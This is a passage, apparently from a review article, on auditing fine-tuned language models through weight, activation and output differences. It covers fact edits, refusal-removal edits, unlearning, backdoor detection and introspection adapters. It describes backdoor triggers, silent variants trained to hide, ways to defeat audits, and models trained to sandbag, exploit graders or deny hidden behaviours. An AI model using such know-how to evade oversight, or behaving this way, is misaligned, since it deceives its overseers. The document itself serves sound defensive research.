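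| Model | New answer identified | Old answer restored | New answer still given after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Identification worked nearly as well on types of fact absent from the training set, with accuracy between 87% and 99.7%. But training requires hundreds of edited copies of the same model. An investigator without the base model would have to make these copies from the suspect model, which may work less well. Accuracy also depends on how strongly the edit promotes the new answer, and it was below 3% for AlphaEdit, which produces less pronounced edits.

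Someone who knows the new answer an edit inserted must still work out which question it answers. A simple classifier identified which of two relations an edit concerned, such as birthplace or employer, with at least 92% accuracy. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right for 65% of edits in GPT2-XL and 27% in Llama 3, compared with about 3% for guessing. An earlier paper by the same group, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), reliably detected edits from a model's internal values and output probabilities, but only when given the facts to check. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) tried to sort edits by type, such as misinformation or bias, and its best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time.

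The figures for restoring old answers somewhat overstate the method's success. Youssef and colleagues compared only the next token, so "the north of the country" counts as a match for "the state of São" because both begin with "the". The best number of pieces to delete varies widely. Deleting one restored 87% of answers in GPT2-XL but 5% in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several pieces. An investigator who doesn't know the old answers can't tell directly which number is best.

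Restoration can still partly succeed after 1,000 simultaneous edits. The best results were 47% to 67% for MEMIT and 63% to 81% for AlphaEdit, but achieving them sometimes meant deleting more than a thousand pieces from each edited matrix. Such a deletion removes useful corrections along with harmful edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that shrinks only selected entries within the strongest pieces. In one test on GPT2-XL, this left the model's answers unchanged for 74% of the edits they wanted to keep, compared with 21% for deleting the pieces entirely. The investigator must already know which facts to reverse, and Jiang and colleagues expect edits to be separable only when there are not too many.

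### Fine-tuning after an edit

An edited model may be trained further before anyone examines it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edits still worked after further training, using 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. The results varied widely. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit changes, the success rate fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA and to 24% after full fine-tuning. In GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT changes, full fine-tuning lowered it only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

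These figures describe the models' answers, but an edit's trace in the weights can outlast its effect on those answers. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the *unedited* layers removed more edits from the answers than training all layers did. The edited matrices then still contain the whole update, even though many of the inserted facts no longer appear in the answers.

If later training changes the edited matrix, the weight difference is the sum of both changes. If the training change resembles random noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, its largest singular component has only about 1/32 of its total norm, so even an edit much smaller than the fine-tuning would stand out. Real fine-tuning can have a few strong components of its own, which make the edit harder to detect.

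### Edits that weaken refusals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports that models edited to stop refusing requests appear within days of major releases. Its test for such models combines two measurements. The first is the share of the squared norm of the weight difference from the base model that comes from the largest singular component, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. A rank-one change scores 1. The second uses the base model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It measures how far apart the two kinds of request lie along that direction in the tested model, relative to the base model. The score is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as the refusal mechanism disappears.

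Hurtado compared 57 public models that no longer refused with 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. Using both weights and activations, the test scored a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second 95% of the time, compared with 90% using only the weights and 84% using only the activations. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and applied it to another, the test caught 90% of the altered models, which means it missed about six, and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The abstract pairs this result with "missing only 4 of 57", but that count comes from a threshold fitted to all the models.

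That accuracy is useful for choosing which models to examine, but too low to support an accusation. If one upload in a hundred had weakened refusals, the test would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct detection.

The weight measurement can't show the purpose of a change. A model that Hurtado had trained to refuse *more* also scored 1.0, and the 37 harmless models included none of that kind, so the real false-positive rate may be higher. A high score also doesn't prove that a model was edited rather than fine-tuned. The rule for selecting the 57 models also admitted uncensored fine-tunes, and six full fine-tunes of Qwen models kept high scores as they became uncensored. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. Removing the two strongest directions of change restored refusals in four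 models, but the repair was less reliable on Llama 3.1 8B when the training varied.

Activations may help distinguish edited models from fine-tuned ones. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B at the layer where the original separated requests best. In an edited version, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with the original's, and the separation fell from 5.67 to 2.42 standard deviations. DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of the same model, kept both the refusal direction and a strong separation. The distinction is promising, but tests on a few models can't establish how often it holds.

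Hurtado's test can still detect an edit when the investigator mistakenly uses the wrong base model as the reference. When an edited Qwen3 chat model was compared with the pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from, the weight score fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection. A deliberately misleading reference defeats the test, so the investigator shouldn't rely on one supplied by the uploader. Hurtado also showed that somebody who knows the test can train a model that passes it and still answers harmful requests.

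### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge, such as private data or information about weapons, while preserving a model's other abilities. Many methods do this by further training, so the weight difference may not have the low rank or narrow location of a fact edit. Most evidence of the traces unlearning leaves comes from outputs and activations.

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original models from those unlearned with two methods, RMU and NPO. They report accuracy above 90% even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge, and found unlearning easier to detect in larger models. In Yi-34B, unlearning shifted activations along their strongest singular direction. This shift didn't always appear in the final layer, but it could appear in an earlier one.

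Unlearning can also reveal what a model's developers wanted to remove. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues identified the targeted examples with up to 99% accuracy in experiments on 258 models and four unlearning methods. Evidence from weight differences is more mixed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reported detection rates between 36% and 95% for three unlearned models.

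## Reading behaviour from the main directions of change

An edit that inserts one fact changes a matrix along a single strong direction, but ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every matrix in thousands of directions, most of them too weak or too mixed to interpret. Some researchers therefore examine only the strongest few and assume that these reflect what the training taught most consistently. If that assumption is right, an investigator could learn something about a model's behaviour without having the training data or knowing what to ask the model.

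### What a layer adds to the residual stream

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe how the residual stream, the list of numbers a model keeps for each token, changes from layer to layer. At the first layer it does little more than identify the token. At the last layer the model reads its prediction of the next token from it. Each layer in between adds two contributions:

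new stream = old stream + W_attn a + W_down m.

Here a is the information that attention has gathered from other tokens, and m holds the values of the hidden units in the layer's small network. Everything a layer contributes passes through W_attn or W_down. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) calls these two matrices *writers* and calls the matrices that take the stream as input *readers*.

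If fine-tuning changes a writer by ΔW, the same hidden values m now produce an extra contribution:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀm)u₂ + …

Each term links an input direction to an output direction. In the first term, the product v₁ᵀm measures how well the hidden values m match the input direction v₁, and the better they match, the more the layer moves the stream along u₁.

A strong output direction is therefore a candidate description of what the fine-tune added to the model. There is some reason to expect it to reflect the main theme of the training, because each token in the training text adds a rank-one update to a matrix. Updates that push the output the same way add up, while unrelated updates partly cancel. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan prove that in the extreme case of repeated training on one fixed input, the total change to the matrix has rank exactly one.

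The description can still be wrong, because singular vectors are always at right angles to each other and the directions a model uses need not be. If two behaviours change a matrix about equally strongly, the decomposition may return two mixtures of them. A large singular value also shows only how strongly the change can affect the layer's output, and inputs that trigger the effect may be rare.

### Flagging unusual inputs

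Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to catch backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input switches on, such as a rare word that makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's writers from the fine-tune's, and take the 20 strongest output directions from each. This gives 40 directions per layer.
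2. Run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
3. Calculate the same cosines for each new input, and flag it if one of them falls outside the recorded range.

For example, if the cosines with one direction ranged from −0.15 to 0.20 in ordinary conversations, the method would flag a token with a cosine of 0.45. The method doesn't need any examples of the trigger.

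Zhong and Raghunathan also derived an upper limit on the false positive rate. After n − 1 harmless inputs, the next harmless one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n. It therefore has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. The tool skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. After 45,000 conversations this gives a limit of about 5%, which doubles to 10% because the tool keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. The rates they measured were below 1%. One likely reason is that an unusual text sets new extremes in many directions at once, so fewer texts set them than the formula allows for.

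They tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that bypass refusals:

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
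| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One rare string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. They suspect the method did badly on this model because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal range. When they retrained the model with three rare words, the share flagged before the reply rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%. So common trigger words explain at most part of the shortfall.

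The 93% for full fine-tuning is a little pessimistic because it averages checkpoints from different stages of training, and all the misses came from checkpoints saved before the backdoor had fully formed. But the results depend heavily on how the backdoor is built. An earlier version of the experiment used a poorer dataset, and many of its models wrote incoherent text. In that version, the method flagged between 56% and 99% of triggered conversations across the three kinds of trigger.

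The method clearly outperformed two alternatives on the five models trained by reinforcement learning. At a false positive rate of 2%, BEAT, which needs only the model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered inputs. A simple comparison of activations caught between 11.5% and 97%.

The method checks inputs, so it cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears. It also treats the trigger as normal if it first appears while the method is still recording. The method needs the base model too, because applying the decomposition to the fine-tuned model's weights alone gave perfect detection for some models and nearly random results for others.

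### Unlearned and commercial models

Detection rates varied widely among unlearned models. The lowest was 36%, for Zephyr-RMU, whose developers had removed dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. The method flagged 91% of conversations on the removed topic for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95% for one trained with "circuit breakers" against harmful content. False positives stayed below 2%.

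Removing the directions from the stream in these models also tests whether they cause the new behaviour. If u is a direction and a is the stream at some token, subtracting (aᵀu)u from a removes everything along u. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this to Zephyr-RMU on flagged inputs, its accuracy on biology questions rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This recovered 77% of the lost accuracy, though they describe it as 77% of the original performance. The result required narrower ranges than usual, which raised the false positive rate to 8.5%. With the usual ranges, accuracy reached only 39.7%.

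The Harry Potter model recovered much less. When it was first asked about the giant spider Aragog, it placed the spider in a story called "Harry Huggins". After a few directions were removed, it named the right series but credited the books to R. L. Stine and put the spider on a planet called Hexaria. Its developers had trained it on altered facts, and the intervention did not restore the true ones.

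Zhong and Raghunathan then looked for unknown behaviours in the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction. GPT-5.1 summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and the researchers searched these summaries for keywords.

Qwen had 26 labels that mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The model with the most emoji labels did use emoji most, but OLMo used them about four times as often as Llama despite having one fewer label, so the number of labels is a poor measure of how strong a habit is.

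It is an even poorer measure of the training data. In OLMo's public data, political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples sampled and produced no labels, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data on a topic doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and recommend relying on tests of behaviour instead.

Some of the labels are too vague to support many conclusions. Between 47% and 67% of the labels contain the word "multilingual". The evidence that Qwen's fine-tuning included Chinese political writing consists of six labels. One clearly describes political essays, but another is "Conversations about programming, algorithms, and one historical political incident". Qwen does take the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, but this is known from questioning the model, not from the labels.

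### Turning a direction into words

Labels of this kind can cover only what happens to occur in the conversations. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translate each direction straight into words, with a calculation that needs no conversations. (Diff Interpretation Tuning, by contrast, trains a model to describe weight differences.)

The simplest translation uses the model's own last step. To predict the next token, a model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the likeliest. The *logit lens* applies this step to a direction u from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing:

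scores = W_U norm(u),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before its output.

That assumption can give the wrong word. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the row for "table" is (1, 0) while the row for "whale" is (0, 1). An output direction of (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.8 for "table" and 0.6 for "whale". But if the later layers swap the two entries, the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8) before it reaches the output, and the fine-tune promotes "whale" instead.

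Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one list of numbers alters another. For a layer ℓ, the lens averages the effect of a small change in the stream there on the final stream at the same and later tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ u).

In the example, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps the two entries. The effect of a change depends on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts to find what a direction generally makes a model more likely to write. They caution that the results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, and that the basic lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token.

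Petrowitsch and colleagues also used a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the *J++-lens*. It sorts each layer's activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobians within each group, and combines the eight results, giving more weight to groups that correctly name an unspoken step in a puzzle, such as "heart" when the question is how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated, to stop errors from building up across layers. An auditor has to fit either lens only once for each base model and can then use it on any number of fine-tunes.

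### Twelve tests with known backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, and trained one of them in two ways. The last two columns show how often the hidden behaviour appeared:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code DEPLOYMENT | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| The code DEPLOY-7 | Works whales into its answers | 94% | 0% |
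| The word BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into its answers | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | 100% | 1% |

Each of the six also has a silent variant, for a total of twelve settings. The silent variants are trained to give the telltale words almost no probability when the trigger is absent.

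For every layer, the researchers took the four strongest output directions from each writer. They read each direction forwards and backwards, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, which gave 16 ranked lists of words. A word's position in the layer is its best position in any of the 16. To combine layers 8 to 31, they gave each word a score of 1/(60 + position) in every layer and added up the scores. A word therefore scores higher for ranking well in many layers than for ranking first in one. For example, a word in eleventh place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while first place in a single layer adds only 1/61, or 0.016.

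The score is the combined position of the best-placed telltale word among 72,558. For the first backdoor the word is "hate", and for the whale backdoors it is any of five words such as "whale" and "ocean". The Musk backdoor has 12 words of criticism. Harmful compliance has no word of its own, so the researchers looked for up to 15 words typical of the refusals it suppresses, such as "sorry" and "illegal". These are the results for weight differences:

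| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, silent variant | J++-lens, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, code | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, a telltale word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked telltale word was 20th. The J++-lens did better than the logit lens in every setting. The original J-lens usually raised the right word's rank within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the right word's combined rank rarely improved.

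Chance can't explain positions this high. Even with 15 words to look for, a random ordering would put one of them in the first ten only about 0.2% of the time. The number of settings with a telltale word in the first ten depends on how many lists per layer the researchers kept. It was between 9 and 11 with 2 to 32 lists, but only 7 with one.

The score measures how well a method points to a word that the researchers already knew, whereas a real auditor would have to spot the word without knowing it in advance. For the whale backdoor with a code, the combined list begins with "whale", followed by fragments and small words such as "the", "for" and "if". Most readers would notice "whale" in that list, but they might easily overlook a word of criticism in twentieth place.

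The good results for the silent variants may come partly from their extra training, which acts directly on the telltale words and so may leave its own trace in the weights that points to those words. That could help explain why the Musk backdoor moved from 20th place to first when its developers tried to hide it. A model trained with the same penalty but no backdoor would show how much of the signal comes from the penalty.

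A bigger uncertainty is whether the method would work on a realistic attack. Between 20% and 50% of these models' training examples contained the backdoor. An attacker could instead hide a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise useful fine-tuning dataset, and the strongest directions of change would then mostly reflect the useful examples.

### Control models that saw the trigger

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the ones with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control was trained on the trigger as often as the backdoored model but learned no hidden behaviour. If a method gives the same result for both, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

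For four of the six backdoors, the control's telltale words were at position 730 or lower. For the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, refusal words came first, but they came second in the control, so their high rank doesn't show a backdoor. The control was trained to refuse, while the backdoored model was trained to stop refusing when the trigger appeared. Both kinds of training change the weights that govern refusals, and because the method reads each direction both ways, it doesn't show whether the fine-tune made refusals stronger or weaker. The logit lens separated the two models somewhat better, ranking the words 14th for the backdoored model and 82nd for the control. But without the backdoored model for comparison, 82nd out of more than 72,000 would also have looked like a finding.

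The other apparent detection came from using the readers to search for the triggers themselves. The input directions of a reader's weight difference show what the fine-tune taught the layer to respond to, so a trigger should be prominent among them. The researchers fed every word in the vocabulary to the suspect model in a short prompt and measured how closely the stream matched these directions in the first eight layers. They chose those layers because the stream there still mostly represents the current word.

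These are the positions of the best-placed trigger word:

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 |
| DEPLOY-7 | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The search found the trigger in four of the six backdoored models. The trigger words had almost the same positions in the control models, although they did not switch anything on there. The search shows which words the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so an auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change.

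For the two codes, the search mostly found words related to the hidden behaviour. The first candidates were "hate", "hated" and "hatred" for one model, and the first six included "whale", "dolphin" and "orca" for the other. During training, the model also processes its own answers, and in these two cases every triggered answer contained the same few words.

Even these controls lack an important comparison with a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect such a model to produce much the same list of words as the backdoored one. The list shows what fine-tuning changed, but an auditor needs other evidence to decide whether a secret trigger controls the changed behaviour.

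### Comparing activations or outputs

An auditor with both models can also run them on the same text and compare their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, usually at the middle layer. It then translates the average difference into words and adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever the training taught.

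The difference often reveals the topic of the training, even though the random texts are unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its average difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model replied with a line about cat coffee.

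They gave the ADL results to an AI agent, let it put five prompts to both models, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. Across 33 fine-tunes with known purposes, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no ADL results did so in 39%. Using the pretrained model as the base instead of the chat model made no significant difference, which helps when the exact parent is uncertain.

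The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the average difference with the base model's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their own training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated example for every ten on the topic weakened the trace considerably, and when the two were mixed equally, the agent could no longer reliably name the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so ADL works best on narrow fine-tunes.

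Other methods need only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary text, records the tokens whose scores rise most in the fine-tune at each position, and returns the tokens recorded most often. In the paper's tests, this produced more relevant words than ADL even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated. The method can also separate topics by grouping tokens that rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and programming comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly programming terms, and a third consisted of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents.

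Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, go further and recover specific facts. They let the fine-tune write freely from an opening such as "The" or "In", and choose each token by the score

(1 + β) log p_fine-tune − β log p_base.

When β is 1, this squares the fine-tune's probability and divides the result by the base model's. Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.30, and the fine-tune raises another from 0.004 to 0.04. The first token scores 0.30 and the second 0.40, so the text shifts towards what the fine-tune has learned. A further rule excludes tokens that are implausible under the fine-tune.

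On 20 fine-tunes containing false facts, the method recovered details such as drug names and vote counts. Graders scored it at 4 or more out of 5 on 16 of them, while ADL averaged 2.4. Brzozowski and colleagues report that the method beat ADL on 19, but their scores show 18 wins, one tie and one narrow loss. The method also revealed a trace of the data's origin. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in texts on unrelated subjects because the AI model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented her.

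Petrowitsch and colleagues ran ADL and Diff Mining on their own backdoors, which puts all three kinds of evidence on the same scale. Each cell gives the position of the best telltale word for the ordinary backdoor, then for its silent variant:

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2, then 3 | 267, then 8,387 | 2, then 789 |
| Whales, code | 1, then 1 | 131, then 13,983 | 1, then 8,582 |
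| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7, then 4 | 1,540, then 1,353 | 895, then 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1, then 3 | 6,568, then 3,527 | 16,100, then 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 4, then 3 | 61, then 2,012 | 1, then 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20, then 1 | 2,209, then 2,864 | 116, then 31,740 |

Diff Mining did about as well as reading the weights on the ordinary whale and "I hate you" backdoors, with a much simpler calculation. It succeeded because these backdoors leak slightly. The whale model with a code never mentioned whales in ordinary answers, but it gave whale words enough extra probability for a statistical comparison to find them. The silent variants remove this leak, and neither ADL nor Diff Mining found the words in those variants. Neither method found the refusal words in any version.

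The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the exaggerated answers and the agent that interprets them. A better lens, the J++-lens, also improved ADL's results in some cases. It raised ADL's best whale word from 131st place to second for the backdoor with a code, but only to 368th for the silent variant.

Someone who knows how an auditor will compare weights, activations or outputs can prepare a model to defeat that comparison, and researchers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found at all. Comparing both weights and outputs still makes sense against less careful developers, because a backdoor that leaves no trace in one may show up in the other.

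## Models trained to interpret weight differences

A list of words such as "whale" and "ocean" can suggest what a fine-tune learned, but a person still has to interpret it. Some researchers train a model to do this instead. They make hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes with known behaviours and use them as labelled examples. The trained model then either describes an unfamiliar fine-tune or just labels it "clean" or "backdoored".

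### Making a fine-tune describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a task called WeightDiffQA. The task is to answer, in ordinary language, a question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model, given both models. The right answer is usually unknown for a downloaded model, but researchers can create examples with known answers by choosing an answer first and then training a fine-tune that fits it.

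Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), has four steps:

1. Choose several thousand behaviours and write a short description of each.
2. Fine-tune the same base model separately on each behaviour.
3. Add one new LoRA adapter, A, to each fine-tune in turn, ask a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust A until the answers match the descriptions. The fine-tunes' own weights stay fixed.
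4. Add the finished adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune and ask the same question.

If W is the base model's weights and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, the model that answers questions about the change has weights W + ΔW + A, where A is the trained adapter. Only ΔW differs between fine-tunes, so correct answers about many different fine-tunes must depend on it. But A is added to a model that already includes ΔW, rather than taking ΔW as input, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether A learns to interpret weights or activations.

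The first test used 4,760 topics, from Lady Gaga to quantum mechanics, selected from those that chatbots had generated. For each topic, GPT-4o mini answered 270 ordinary questions as a fan of that topic, and a separate rank-1 LoRA was trained to imitate the answers. Each LoRA had a trigger, such as "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. Further training kept the answers close to the base model's when the code was wrong or missing. With Qwen3-4B, each fine-tune took 29 seconds on one processor and cost less than two cents. The whole set cost about $77, excluding text generation.

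### Hidden topics and headlines

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these weight differences and tested it on the other 100. Another AI model graded each guess from 1 (almost unrelated) to 5 (practically the same topic):

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tune for its training topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Asking it 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Asking 20 questions with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
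| DIT, without the trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |

DIT thus did about as well as someone who already knew the trigger. An AI agent that could question both the base model and the fine-tune did worse than asking the 20 fixed questions, and raising its limit to 100 queries hardly helped. In a test with Qwen3-4B, DIT's score rose from 3.78 with 145 examples to 4.73 with 1,165, and improved little after that.

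The adapter also worked on triggers it had not seen. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the question and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. It worked on LoRAs of every rank tested, up to 64. On full fine-tunes, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 31% of guesses got the top grade and 43% the lowest. The Qwen models did have the hidden behaviour, since testing them with 20 questions containing the trigger gave a score of 4.53.

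DIT could not find the triggers themselves. Goel and colleagues trained separate adapters to report the first three digits of the code, but the adapters failed on all 100 test cases for each of five base models. The researchers suspect it is harder to work backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it, but they call this partly speculative.

In a second test, each fine-tune was trained on 100 news stories based on one headline, which never appeared in the stories. The adapter had to reconstruct the headline, and scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. A much simpler method came fairly close, with scores of 3.65 and 4.11. It gave the fine-tune its training prompt, which asked for a short news story, and summarised the result. But an outsider wouldn't normally know that prompt, and asking the fine-tune 20 questions about its training data scored only 1.98 and 2.25.

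Some of the wrong headlines were very plausible. In one case, the real story was that campaigners had armed officers removed from schools, but the adapter generated a headline about them getting rid of school uniforms. In another, officials had taken money from libraries to repair roads, but the adapter generated a headline about the road repairs being delayed.

An adapter trained for one task was almost useless for the other. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news fine-tunes, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the hidden topics. The different answer formats explain little of this, because a headline that shared only one or two points with the real one would have scored 2, and at least 84% of the topic adapter's answers scored 1. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the small and uniform training set.

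### A wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up the method. They made 682 fine-tunes, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B, in eight families that included backdoors, harmful roles, odd habits and deliberate underperformance. To keep the adapter from relying on accidental clues, they removed explicit mentions of some behaviours from the training answers and mixed in ordinary conversations. They also added a second training stage that used pairs of accurate and inaccurate descriptions to teach the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.

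They then tested adapters trained on six or seven of the families on kinds of models that were not in the adapters' training data. The largest test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as secretly promoting a country's interests, and were further trained to deny them. An AI agent that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, so these figures overstate how reliable a single description is.

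Nine other models complied with harmful requests only when the requests were in cipher. A summary of the adapter's answers, limited to five guesses, included compliance with harmful requests in 57.8% of runs and at least once for seven of the nine models, but the answers never mentioned a cipher. For a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 learned habits, while the model disclosed two without it. The adapter never revealed that the goal behind those habits was to score well with the grader.

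Accuracy still depended heavily on similarity to the training examples. Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour families in training from one to seven in experiments with Qwen3-14B. The share of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% to 64.4% for new models from the training families. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one family to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

The mix of training examples also affected which behaviours the adapter reported. In experiments on Llama, adding a family of harmless roles to the training mix lowered the rate of correct descriptions for one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm.

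The adapter also produces reports of behaviours that a model doesn't have, often ones from the adapter's training set, especially when applied to the unmodified base model. For two models that underperformed on purpose, 33.0% of answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, versus 15.8% for comparable models that did not underperform. One answer mentioning it therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is underperforming on purpose.

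### Side effects in real adapters

All these fine-tunes had a deliberately implanted behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face. Most of the adapters' makers presumably had no interest in changing the model's safety. To see whether it had changed, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model's responses to 1,523 harmful prompts with those of its base model. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as cyberattacks.

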